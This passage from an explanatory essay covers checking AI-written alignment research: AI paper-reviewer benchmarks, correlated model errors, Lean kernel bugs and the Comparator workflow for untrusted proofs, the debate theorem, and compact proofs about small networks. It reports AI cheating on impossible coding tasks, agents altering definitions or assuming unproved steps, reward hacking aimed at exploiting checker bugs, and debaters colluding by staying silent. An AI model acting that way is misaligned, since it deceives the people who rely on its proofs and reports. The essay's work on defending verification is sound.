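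This matters for alignment because some of the most dangerous errors would be omissions. Suppose again that an honesty test covers only situations in which an AI has nothing to gain by lying. Every sentence in a paper about the test could be true, and a reviewer would have to notice that nobody tested the AI when it could gain by lying.

The benchmarks also focus on errors that can be located in the text. Zubeldia and colleagues excluded missing controls, inadequate experiments and questionable interpretations because these are harder to score and often have no clear right answer. Safety assessments depend on judgments about such problems, so a catch rate of 70% or 80% on planted errors may be a poor guide to how well AI would review a safety assessment.

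False alarms matter too, since a reviewer could catch every error by objecting to every sentence. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten possible problems each time it reads a paper, with a 10% chance that one of them is a critical error. Someone who runs it ten times has to sort through about 100 complaints to find one that matters. When Zubeldia and colleagues ran their reviewers on unmodified papers, fewer than 10% of most systems' complaints were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were false much more often, 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Some smaller models object so often that their complaints are nearly useless. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B claimed to find "clear errors" in almost every published article it read.

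### How do human reviewers compare?

These benchmarks measure how many errors AI systems catch, but they do not provide a comparable rate for human referees. The real mistakes that Jayaram and colleagues collected offer some evidence about human reviewers, because the papers' authors missed all of them at first. But they do not show how often people miss errors, because the collection excludes mistakes that authors caught in time.

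The same team let authors run Google's tool on their papers before submitting them to two computer science conferences. In a survey, 12% of respondents at STOC, a theory conference, and 35% at ICML, a machine-learning conference, said the tool had found significant gaps in their theoretical results, defined as problems that took more than an hour to fix. The respondents may not be typical, but many experts had evidently overlooked serious problems in their own work.

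Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. The best human reviewer of each paper was correct most often, at 92% of criticisms, compared with 86% for GPT-5.2 and 82% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. But 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer and 36% for the worst.

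Human reviewers also overlook a great deal. On average, a second human reviewer raised only 26% of the points the first had raised, and an AI reviewer raised 27%. Some of the points they left out were probably too minor to mention, and others were wrong. Still, if a single reviewer, human or AI, reports no problems with a paper, that is weak evidence that it has none.

### Do different models miss the same errors?

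Using several reviewers can help when each one misses a lot, but it works best when they miss different things. AI reviewers' criticisms overlap more than those of human reviewers. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms that two reviewers had made of the same paper. About 3% of the pairs from two human reviewers made the same point, compared with 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers.

Even allowing for their shorter length, the AI reviews repeated each other more than the human reviews did. Two AI reviews with four criticisms each give 16 pairs, and 21% of 16 is about three matches, so most of the second review repeats the first. Two human reviews with nine criticisms each give 81 pairs, of which 3% is two or three matches, leaving most of the second review new.

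Combining AI reviewers still helps. When Nguyen and colleagues pooled the findings of models from six companies, the share of planted errors caught rose from 71.6% to 83.3%. Litvak got from 71% to 93% by pooling 11 systems, though he did not measure how many false alarms this added. But about 1 in 6 errors escaped all six models in Nguyen's test, whereas fewer than 1 in 100 would have if the models had missed errors independently. This does not prove that the models share a flaw, because some errors may be hard for any reader to see. Either way, anyone who assumed independence would trust the panel far too much.

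*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured shared mistakes more directly, by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. This happened more often when the models came from the same developer, and also when both were accurate. The link with accuracy is worrying because it suggests that as models improve, their remaining mistakes become more alike.

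Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21 (0 means no relationship and 1 means they always erred together), so the ten provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Switching to a different kind of AI may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper, faster type of model designed to make decisions.

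AI reviewers may also favour work that resembles their own. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), they accepted 78% of AI-written papers and 49% of human-written ones. That gap does not prove favouritism, because the AI-written papers could have been better. But in research by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, cited by Zubeldia and colleagues, language models recognized and favoured their own writing. Zubeldia's team used judges from three different companies to score its benchmark.

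### Why teams of agents may check less

Adding agents can also reduce the amount of checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of copies of the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

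In some runs, one agent did all the work, and in others, a manager divided it among eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 5 with the older Opus 4.1. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

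Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the problem to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it would harm patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents, though the link was weaker on the news task.

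Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. In the most reliable solution, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one agent took responsibility for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code.

The experiments used only Claude models and did not involve reviewing papers, but a team of AI reviewers could easily have the same problem. If one agent checks the statistics and another checks the code, each may assume that someone else is checking whether the experiment supports the conclusion. It would make sense to assign that job explicitly to one agent.

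### Are AI errors harder to spot than human ones?

Human researchers also make undetected errors, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI-written alignment research may be harder to spot. The evidence is much stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

The best-supported reason is that errors in AI-written research are more correlated. Agents that share weights, training data and training methods are likely to make similar mistakes, and the studies of AI judges and reviewers found substantial overlap in mistakes even between models from different companies. However, those studies measured how models answer questions and evaluate text, so they don't show how often several agents would reach the same wrong conclusion about an alignment experiment.

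Another reason is the volume of research. Reviewers may have to rush, and a safety assessment could draw on so many papers that nobody can work out how they depend on one another. Scientific conferences are already under strain. Jayaram and colleagues report that submissions to three leading AI conferences rose from 23,838 in 2023 to 45,354 in 2025, and they estimate 73,883 for 2026. AI probably did not cause all of this growth. Jayaram and colleagues also cite a Pangram analysis which found that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-written, against the conference's rules. Research on AI reviewers is affected too. Litvak built his benchmark with Claude's help and acknowledges that he did not check all 100 planted errors by hand.

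AI agents may also make "alien" mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which could reveal to the model under test what the researchers are looking for. Kim and colleagues provide some indirect support. They identified 16 recurring weaknesses in AI reviewers that human reviewers did not share, including not knowing a subfield's customary methods and losing track of information in long papers. But differences between people and AI can also be useful. About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had mentioned, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct.

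The benchmarks' catch rates may overstate how often reviewers would catch errors in AI-written research. Developers train models partly on human approval, which teaches the models to avoid mistakes that people notice but not mistakes that people miss. The errors that remain would then be the ones most likely to get past a human reviewer. None of the benchmarks tests this, because their planted errors were not selected for having already fooled people.

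Models still make many errors that people can see, such as the unsupported claims in MLReplicate. Bowkis and colleagues also note that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. If developers train away such visible failures, it will be hard to tell whether models have become more reliable or only better at looking reliable.

Finally, aligning a superintelligence may require arguments that people cannot follow, perhaps because they use unfamiliar concepts or rely on patterns in enormous amounts of data. There is no direct evidence on this yet, and benchmarks made from papers that human experts understand cannot provide it. If such an argument is in ordinary language, people also cannot check it with a proof assistant's kernel, the small program that verifies each step of a formal proof.

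## What does a machine-checked proof guarantee when its author is an untrusted AI?

Lean's kernel checks every proof by the same rules, even when the author is a model trying to cheat. But an accepted proof establishes only that the formal statement follows from the axioms, and only if the kernel works correctly. Readers still have to trust the statement, the assumptions and the kernel, and an untrusted author could exploit a weakness in any of them.

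The problem now comes up constantly, because AI writes so much formal mathematics. OpenAI released 722 papers of results in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. The three papers it withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code, which is evidence in Lean's favour. But Kevin Buzzard warns on his blog, Xena, that AI-written Lean code needs some tests before people trust it. As of mid-November, nobody had run them systematically on OpenAI's papers.

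### Proving the wrong statement

A *misformalization* is a formal statement that differs in meaning from its informal original. In January 2026, one turned up in a project to formalize the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers become rarer among larger numbers. The project needed a proof of an inequality, but GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had translated it into Lean incorrectly. AlphaProof, an AI system that writes formal proofs, then proved the incorrect version very quickly.

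The original contained the term n^(3/2). When Lean divides one natural number by another, it drops the remainder, so it accepts this:

```lean
example : (3 / 2 : Nat) = 1 := rfl
```

Lean rounded the exponent 3/2 down to 1, so it treated n^(3/2) as n. If n is 100, the intended value is 1,000, but the formal statement gives 100. The proof was valid, but it proved a different statement from the one intended.

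Tao (2026), in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, says he was probably at fault for not reviewing Copilot's translation carefully enough. The translation compiled and "looked" right. He adds that a human formalizer might have noticed that the inequality was suspiciously easy to prove, whereas an AI tool may just prove it and continue.

Tao considers this a minor setback. Somebody would eventually have tried to use the inequality in a larger proof and found that it was not the statement they needed. But this safeguard works only for intermediate results. Nothing in the project builds on the final theorem, so if its statement is wrong, Lean may never give anyone a reason to recheck it.

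### What audits of AI formalizations found

Many projects report success if the code compiles and contains no `sorry`, the Lean keyword that marks a missing proof. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* describes a project that met this standard, in which AI agents, with some human direction, formalized Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a result from algebraic geometry. An expert reviewer still found serious problems with the definitions and with how general the theorem was.

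Some of the reviewer's other complaints were about poor file organization, which makes code harder to reuse but does not make a theorem wrong. After the agents revised their work, a second expert review found that they had dealt well with specific complaints that a program could check but were still weak at choosing definitions.

Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on a larger scale in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*. They had agents formalize a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations, then asked an AI judge whether each Lean statement implies the textbook's statement and whether the reverse holds. The judge normally counted a Lean statement as divergent if it did not imply the textbook's, because someone could prove it without proving what the book says.

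By this measure, 42% of the statements diverged. In one case, the textbook states a theorem about n × n matrices for every n, but the agents proved it only for n = 1 through 7, with a separate proof for each. In another, the textbook defines three related quantities, but the agents defined only one. Elsewhere they added conditions that the textbook does not require.

The judge was somewhat too strict. Two of the researchers graded 20 of the statements and agreed with all ten of the judge's approvals but only eight of its ten objections. If the same ratio held for all the objections, the true rate would be about a third, which is still very high for a project with no missing proofs or extra axioms.

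Meek and colleagues also applied their test to two formalizations by other groups, and found that 25% and 18% of the statements diverged. The 25% figure is weak evidence about how well the Lean code matches the textbooks, because the judge mostly compared the code with descriptions that the same AI system had written. The 18% figure comes from a textbook on algebraic combinatorics. Mathlib covers that subject much better than numerical analysis, which Meek and colleagues think may explain the lower rate. Agents working in a new field have to write more of the definitions themselves, and each definition could be wrong.

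The obvious remedy is for a person to compare the statements with the original. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a library of formalized economics and computer science papers designed around this step. One of the papers, on surge pricing for drivers, takes 142,131 lines of Lean to prove, but the workflow puts each paper's statements and definitions in a short separate file. A person can then compare each one with the original and record whether they match.

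People have hardly done any of this checking. The 11 papers that Garg lists as fully formalized contain 203 statements to check. People had reviewed ten of them, all from the same paper, and were unsure about two. An AI judge had reviewed all 203 and approved 200, but it was the same kind of agent that had written the translations, and Garg acknowledges that it might make the same mistakes.

Human review is scarce partly because few economists read Lean. Garg gives the example of a definition of Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between options whose value is uncertain. The definition is only a few lines long, but he says he cannot easily tell whether it is right.

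Both projects also tried *back-translation*, in which one AI translates the Lean code into ordinary mathematical language and a second AI compares the result with the original. The first AI sees only the Lean code, so it cannot be misled by what the author meant to say. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tested a model on 100 conjectures, used the same method, and instructed the translator to preserve any errors instead of repairing them. Back-translation helps find suspicious statements, but it is still a form of AI review. In Meek and colleagues' audit, it agreed with the direct comparison on only 73% to 78% of statements.

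### Axioms and added assumptions

A correct statement can also rest on something that nobody has proved. Lean has a command, `#print axioms`, that lists every axiom on which a theorem ultimately depends. In ordinary mathematics, the list usually contains at most three:

- `propext` allows people to treat two statements as equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` allows them to treat equivalent things as equal, as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction.
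- `Classical.choice` allows them to pick an element from any collection that is not empty.

*Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for R-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026), a physics paper whose Lean code Claude helped to write, reports only these three axioms for all its main results. If Claude had used an axiom of its own or a `sorry` in one of those proofs, it would have appeared in the list, with the `sorry` shown as `sorryAx`.

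The list does not include assumptions that the author puts into the theorem itself. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone has defined `Goldbach` to mean exactly that, and an agent submits this:

```lean
theorem goldbach (h : Goldbach) : Goldbach := h
```

Lean accepts the proof, which uses no axioms. But the part in brackets is an assumption, so the proof shows only that if Goldbach's conjecture is true, then it is true. Such an assumption is easy to notice here, but harder when it is one of twenty conditions or inside a definition in another file.

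An assumption that can never hold is just as bad. There are no natural numbers less than 0, so Lean will accept a proof that all of them are prime, and another that none of them are. Likewise, a theorem about "every system that meets conditions A, B and C" applies to no system if A and B contradict each other.

Added assumptions are often legitimate. One of the papers in EconCSLib claimed that a certain variance always decreases, but the agents could prove this only by assuming that a probability was strictly between 0 and 1. The assumption was reasonable, since at exactly 0 or 1 there is no variance left to reduce. The paper had not mentioned this assumption, so formalization made the paper more precise.

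For two of the partly formalized papers, Garg knowingly assumed standard results from complexity theory that no Lean library contained yet. He also reports that agents sometimes assumed an intermediate step they were supposed to prove, as Axiom's agents did during their work on finite simple groups. Lean treats all these assumptions the same way, so a person has to decide which are acceptable.

### Bugs in the checker

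The Collatz conjecture is a famous problem about a simple procedure. Take any positive whole number. If it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, triple it and add 1. The conjecture is that repeating this always leads to 1. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the conjecture in Lean, which he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it because it exploited bugs in both. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda, the main independent kernel, in a different programming language.

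skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes Leonardo de Moura's explanation at length. Lean's kernel had failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. Nanoda did check that part, but it left out a different check. In the place that Lean's kernel never inspected, the disproof contained something that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted.

On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. If a kernel accepts a proof of a contradiction, it can be used to prove any statement, true or false. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after his report. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's current version no longer had it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report.

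A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one, because its developers had copied the official kernel's approach to these definitions.

The three kernels would still have given good protection against an honest mistake. According to de Moura, an author could trigger the bug only by writing a special program that sends a definition straight to the kernel. Lean normally checks definitions first and would have caught this one. An author is very unlikely to do this by accident and also hit an unrelated bug in nanoda. But an author looking for a proof that both kernels will accept can search for exactly that combination.

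AI is making this kind of search easier. Patrick Hulin found another bug in Lean's kernel with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it six days before Gopinathan's report. People have also used AI to help find seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, the proof assistant Gonthier used to formalize the four-colour theorem.

Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead people. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a screenshot of Lean marking a very short, bogus proof of the theorem as correct. The cause was a flaw in how Lean handled pieces of text. Trail of Bits, a security company, found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

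In all these cases, people reported the bugs and developers fixed them, so AI has probably made proof assistants safer so far. But an AI that can find such a bug for a security researcher could also use one to get a false proof accepted.

### Could a false proof fool the experts?

In 2026, two specialists in formal verification bet $256 on whether, within a year, somebody would publish an AI-written Lean proof that is false but survives expert scrutiny for at least 48 hours. The money will go to a charity of the winner's choice.

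The proof must pass Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from authors who may be dishonest. At least two experienced Lean programmers must examine and discuss it. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement.

The specialist who is betting on a false proof points to how developers train AI. Lean clearly accepts or rejects every proof, which makes it attractive for reinforcement learning. Models trained this way often learn *reward hacking*, which means getting the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. If a bug in Lean is easier to find than a proof, training could teach a model to look for bugs. A model that learned to get past Lean and developers' other monitoring might also be good at deceiving people. Working in computer security has also taught the specialist never to assume that a system has no vulnerabilities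 left.

His opponent agrees with much of this. He writes and reviews programs that extend Lean, and he expects more kernel bugs and more attempts to exploit them. But he thinks experts would find an exploit quickly, because a proof that gets a false result past the kernel usually looks wrong in some other way. In the Collatz case, if you write out the faulty definition as normal Lean code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Experts could automatically run this test on every definition in a proof. The code needed to interfere with Lean is also distinctive, and a simple text search can sometimes find it.

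He is less confident when the proof is very long. People can audit a small file well, but AI systems can produce 100 million lines, and an exploit could be spread across many places that each look harmless. He also says he has thought less about mistakes in the statement, where the tools he relies on would help little.

Even if he wins, the result will be only modestly reassuring. A false proof will not count unless someone recognizes it as false during the year. The bet also concerns proofs that attract expert attention. A supposed solution to a famous problem gets that attention within hours, but around 325 of OpenAI's papers came with Lean code, and most proofs in alignment research would probably attract far fewer readers.

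### How to check a proof from an untrusted author

The recommended procedure divides the work so that people read as little as possible and the AI's code gets no opportunity to interfere:

1. A person writes or carefully reads the statement and its definitions, and keeps them in a file that the AI cannot change.
2. A computer builds the AI's proof in isolation.
3. Comparator confirms that the AI has proved exactly the statement in the trusted file.
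4. Comparator confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. Several independent kernels check the proof.

*Robust Passive Quantum Memory in Three Dimensions, Part I* (2026) is an example of the first step. Its author chose the problem and the overall strategy, and Google's Gemini 4 did most of the detailed mathematics. The main conclusions are in a short file, `Challenge.lean`, which contains two theorems and the few definitions they need. Readers can start there to see what Lean has verified.

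The Lean file omits background results and corollaries in the paper that the two theorems do not need, and in several places its proof differs from the written one. "Verified in Lean" therefore covers the two theorems, but not necessarily every argument in the paper.

Isolation is necessary because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean is building it. Honest authors use these programs to write new tactics, but a dishonest author could use them to change how Lean reads the rest of the file or even to alter Lean itself. The bug that Hulin found could be exploited only by a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, this is why Comparator's users were safe from it.

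Comparator builds the AI's solution in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. The sandbox outputs only a plain list of definitions, statements and proof terms, which cannot run code. Comparator then compares the statement in this list with the one in the trusted file. This catches an agent that has quietly added an assumption or changed a definition, provided the trusted file is correct.

Comparator has a list of permitted axioms, usually the three standard ones, and rejects a proof that uses any others.

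The last step guards against bugs like the one in the Collatz case, which got past Comparator. The Lean notes on that bug advise anyone dealing with malicious proofs to upgrade both nanoda and Lean, since an attacker can combine old bugs in the two. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a project that followed this approach, checking its proofs with nanoda as well as Lean's own kernel.

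People who want to use more than two kernels have many to choose from. In late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public testing site, listed 36 checkers, some of them variants of one another. The site tests them on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs, while several others accepted at least one. A perfect score is a good sign, but the tests can include only the kinds of error that somebody has already thought of.

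If every step succeeds, the remaining risk of a kernel bug is small, especially when the author is honest. The first step is the weakest because it depends on a person understanding the statement, and the other four steps cannot make up for a mistake there.

### What experts had to judge in the Yang–Mills proof

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a Lean proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and physicists have used it successfully for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined. Five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, agreed to examine the proof before its release. The committee's task was to interpret the result, according to the *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* from KITP, the institute where Gross works.

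The reviewers did not have to check the proof line by line. In early November, they were checking that the definitions and problem statement matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the Lean version agreed with OpenAI's informal account. Lausson (2026), in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*, reports that the committee announced the proof's release on November 9, after weeks of complaints from mathematicians who wanted to see it.

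Later that month, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, so the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests of its own, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

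A statement about this subject can be too weak. For example, *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a separate library meant to state the most famous open problems formally, includes a version of the Yang–Mills problem. According to its documentation, the statement does not properly connect the theory to Yang–Mills theory or to relativity. Someone could therefore "prove" it with a two-dimensional toy model.

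The committee also had to judge attribution, which has no formal counterpart. Douglas and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. This does not affect the theorem's truth, but readers need to know which ideas are new and where the others came from.

The Yang–Mills case also shows the limits of Buzzard's argument that Axiom's proof of the classification is good evidence for the definitions. That argument works when a statement is so exact that most mistakes would make it false. OpenAI's theorem is that something with certain properties exists, and if the author forgets one of them, the theorem becomes easier to prove. Lean will accept a proof of the weaker theorem, and only someone who knows the subject can notice the omission. A theorem that an AI system is safe would have the same weakness, because leaving a danger out of the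 definition of "safe" would make the theorem easier to prove.

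## Which parts of alignment research can be proved?

Before Lean can check a claim about an AI system, somebody has to state the claim in mathematics. This is fairly easy for some parts of alignment research, but nobody knows how to do it for others. Researchers have proved theorems about idealized versions of debate and about very small neural networks. Others hope to prove that an AI's actions are safe according to a mathematical model of the world. Proofs can also cover the software and statistics behind an experiment. These proofs rest on different assumptions, some of which are as hard to check as the original alignment problem is to solve.

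### A theorem about debate

Under the 2018 debate theorem, an honest debater may need an impractically large amount of computation to defend a true answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves a version in which the honest debater needs only a manageable amount, even against an opponent with unlimited computation.

In one example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. She writes a list of instructions: find the relevant studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, and combine the rest statistically. Following the instructions requires many human judgments, such as whether a particular study is flawed. To save people from making all of them, one AI does the work and another looks for mistakes.

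The theorem has five ingredients. (The names Alice, Bob and Vera come from Irving's Lean code.)

- The *procedure* is the list of instructions. It takes T steps and ends in "yes" or "no".
- The *oracle* represents human judgment. It answers each yes-or-no question at random, with a fixed probability of "yes" for that question, because people do not always agree.
- *Alice* carries out the procedure and argues that the answer is yes.
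- *Bob* checks her work and argues that the answer is no.
- *Vera* is the judge. She can consult the oracle, which in practice means asking people, but she wants to do this as little as possible.

At each step, Alice states how likely the oracle is to say yes. For example, she might say there is a 3/4 probability that a rater would call a certain study flawed. If Bob accepts this, the debaters generate a random number together, so that neither can rig it, and use it to settle the step. If Bob objects, the debate stops and Vera puts that question to many raters. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise Bob wins. If Bob never objects, Vera accepts the result of the last step.

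Vera therefore checks at most one step, however long the procedure is. But Alice could try to cheat by shifting every probability by too little for Vera to notice, so that the small changes add up to a different answer. To rule this out, the theorem requires the procedure to be stable, or *K-Lipschitz*, which means that changing each of the oracle's probabilities by at most ε changes the probability of a final "yes" by less than K × ε.

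Some natural procedures are not stable enough. Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps and passes only if a rater approves every one. The plan always passes if raters approve each step with probability 1, but passes about 37% of the time (0.999^1000) if that probability is 0.999. A change of 0.001 in the oracle therefore changes the plan's chance of passing by 0.63, so K must be more than 600. Long arguments in which every step has to hold have the same structure, and they are common in alignment research.

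The right answer is yes if the procedure would end in "yes" more than two thirds of the time with real people making all the judgments. For a stable procedure, the theorem guarantees that when the right answer is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever Bob does. When the right answer is no, an honest Bob keeps Alice's chance of winning to at most 2/5. Repetition improves these odds. If Vera holds 101 independent debates and goes with the majority, she will be right about 98% of the time.

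The costs grow as follows, where *l* is the length of a question to the oracle:

| Cost | Grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Each debater's work | K² × T × log T |
| Vera's total work | K² + *l* × log T |
| Questions Vera asks people | K² |

The number of questions does not depend on T, so a procedure could become a million times longer without needing more human judgments. This helps only if K is much smaller than the square root of T, which rules out the 1,000-step plan above. Even if K were 1, Vera would need about 20 million answers to settle one objection, by the formula in the published protocol. A more careful analysis might reduce this, but the theorem describes how the number of questions scales and does not estimate how many a real debate would need.

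### What the debate theorem leaves out

Irving formalized the theorem in Lean. His announcement, *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (2023), calls it "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step". According to Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean version proves that the protocol gives the right answer and counts the questions each player asks the oracle, but not the players' other computation. It also takes its random numbers from an outside source, so it does not check the step in which the debaters generate them together. Irving and his coauthors advise readers to trust the constants in the Lean version over those in the paper.

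Lean's kernel has therefore confirmed that the protocol works for the idealized players. Real models and real people could differ from them in several ways:

- *People may be wrong.* The theorem defines the right answer as the one that human judgment would lead to. If raters consistently overlook a certain kind of flaw, an honest debater will win by defending the wrong conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong about some questions.
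- *Models may predict people badly.* The honest debater has to know how likely people are to say yes to any question that comes up.
- *The argument may be too hard for people.* The theorem covers only arguments that a person could have checked in full, given enough time.
- *Training may not produce honest debaters.* The theorem shows that a good honest strategy exists. Developers would still have to find it by training models against each other.
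- *The debaters may cooperate.* After training, the plan is to trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects, without consulting people. If both models wanted to mislead their users, Bob could simply stay silent.

The first assumption fails by definition on hard-to-supervise tasks, where human judgment is systematically flawed. The theorem could help people judge much longer pieces of work, but it cannot make their judgment more accurate.

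### Are there enough definitions to formalize?

AI safety has many mathematical results, but few besides the debate theorem have been formalized in Lean. In an application on Manifund, a website for funding projects, a mathematician proposed to formalize more of them. The candidates included work by the alignment researchers John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy, and older results from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

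The proposal divided the work according to what Lean can check. The mathematician would write the definitions and theorem statements without AI, along with small test theorems to catch mistakes in the definitions. AI systems would write most of the proofs, and Comparator would confirm that they had proved the right statements. The applicant proposed this partly because they had seen Claude Code change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove.

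The applicant asked for at least $7,000, enough for two months. As of late July 2026 nobody had offered any money, so the project had not gone ahead.

The application's author acknowledges its limits and thinks theoretical AI safety is held back more by a lack of good definitions and conjectures than by a lack of proofs. People would like to prove that an AI system is safe, but they have no good mathematical definition of "safe".

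A recent project on *natural latents*, a proposed mathematical account of why different minds might arrive at the same concepts, supports this view. Researchers wanted to show that if a certain kind of random variable exists, a simpler, non-random one exists that is worse by at most some constant factor. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* reports that Claude Fable got the factor down to 698. Further improvements, with Lean proofs, took it to 517, then 96, then below 7. Progress on the proof was fast once people had written a precise statement. These proofs do not address whether natural latents describe the concepts inside real AI systems.

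Theorems about ideal agents have a similar gap. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent will be *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down, if its objectives have a certain structure, with safety ranked above performance. But developers train a language model and then try to find out what objectives it has learned, rather than writing the objectives themselves. To apply the theorem, they would need to show that training had produced objectives with the right structure, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

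It is also easy to label a theorem as proving more than it does. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents a Lean proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a rigorous foundation for AI alignment. The theorem shows that anyone whose preferences obey a few consistency rules acts as if maximizing the average value of some quantity. This holds for harmful preferences as well as good ones, so the theorem does not show that an AI is aligned. The Lean code includes the comment "The AI avoids catastrophic outcomes", but Lean ignores comments when it checks a proof.

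### Proofs about trained networks

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved theorems about trained networks, though very small ones. They trained 151 transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of all possible inputs.

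The researchers wanted to prove a lower bound on a given network's accuracy. The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, and count the correct answers. This is exact, but it quickly requires too much computation as the inputs get longer. Gross told Filan (2025), in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that it takes about a minute and a half for inputs of four numbers, but for 20 numbers it would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4.

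A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the network works. Gross and colleagues examined the network's internals and found that it gives larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copies the number with the most attention. They used this to avoid checking every input. For example, they showed that if such a network is correct on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be correct on the inputs that combine them. Shorter proofs grouped more cases together and assumed the worst about each group.

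| Proof method | Accuracy proved, on average | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Group similar cases and assume the worst | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without a trick for combining estimates | 34.9% | 2 million |

The networks are the same in every row, and only the amount of their accuracy that the researchers could prove changes. Among the shortest proofs, those based on a more faithful description of the network generally gave better results, so Gross and colleagues suggest using proofs to measure how well researchers understand a network. If an AI claimed to explain what a network does, people could judge the explanation by how short and strong a proof it makes possible.

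The main obstacle to proving things about larger networks is noise. A trained network contains many small effects that seem to do nothing useful and mostly cancel out. Suppose there are 100 of them, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Their total will typically be around 10 in size, but it could be 100, and a proof has to allow for 100 unless somebody can rule that out. In one of the proofs, allowing for the worst case made the estimated error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the accuracy bound was useless.

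*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tackles another obstacle, which is that people had to design each proof by hand. A *crosscoder* is a tool that describes the activity in many layers of a network using one shared set of features. The paper shows how to turn this description into a proof automatically. The proof has to keep track of how far the description could be from the real network. If the error entering a layer is at most ε, the error leaving it is at most

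K × ε + δ,

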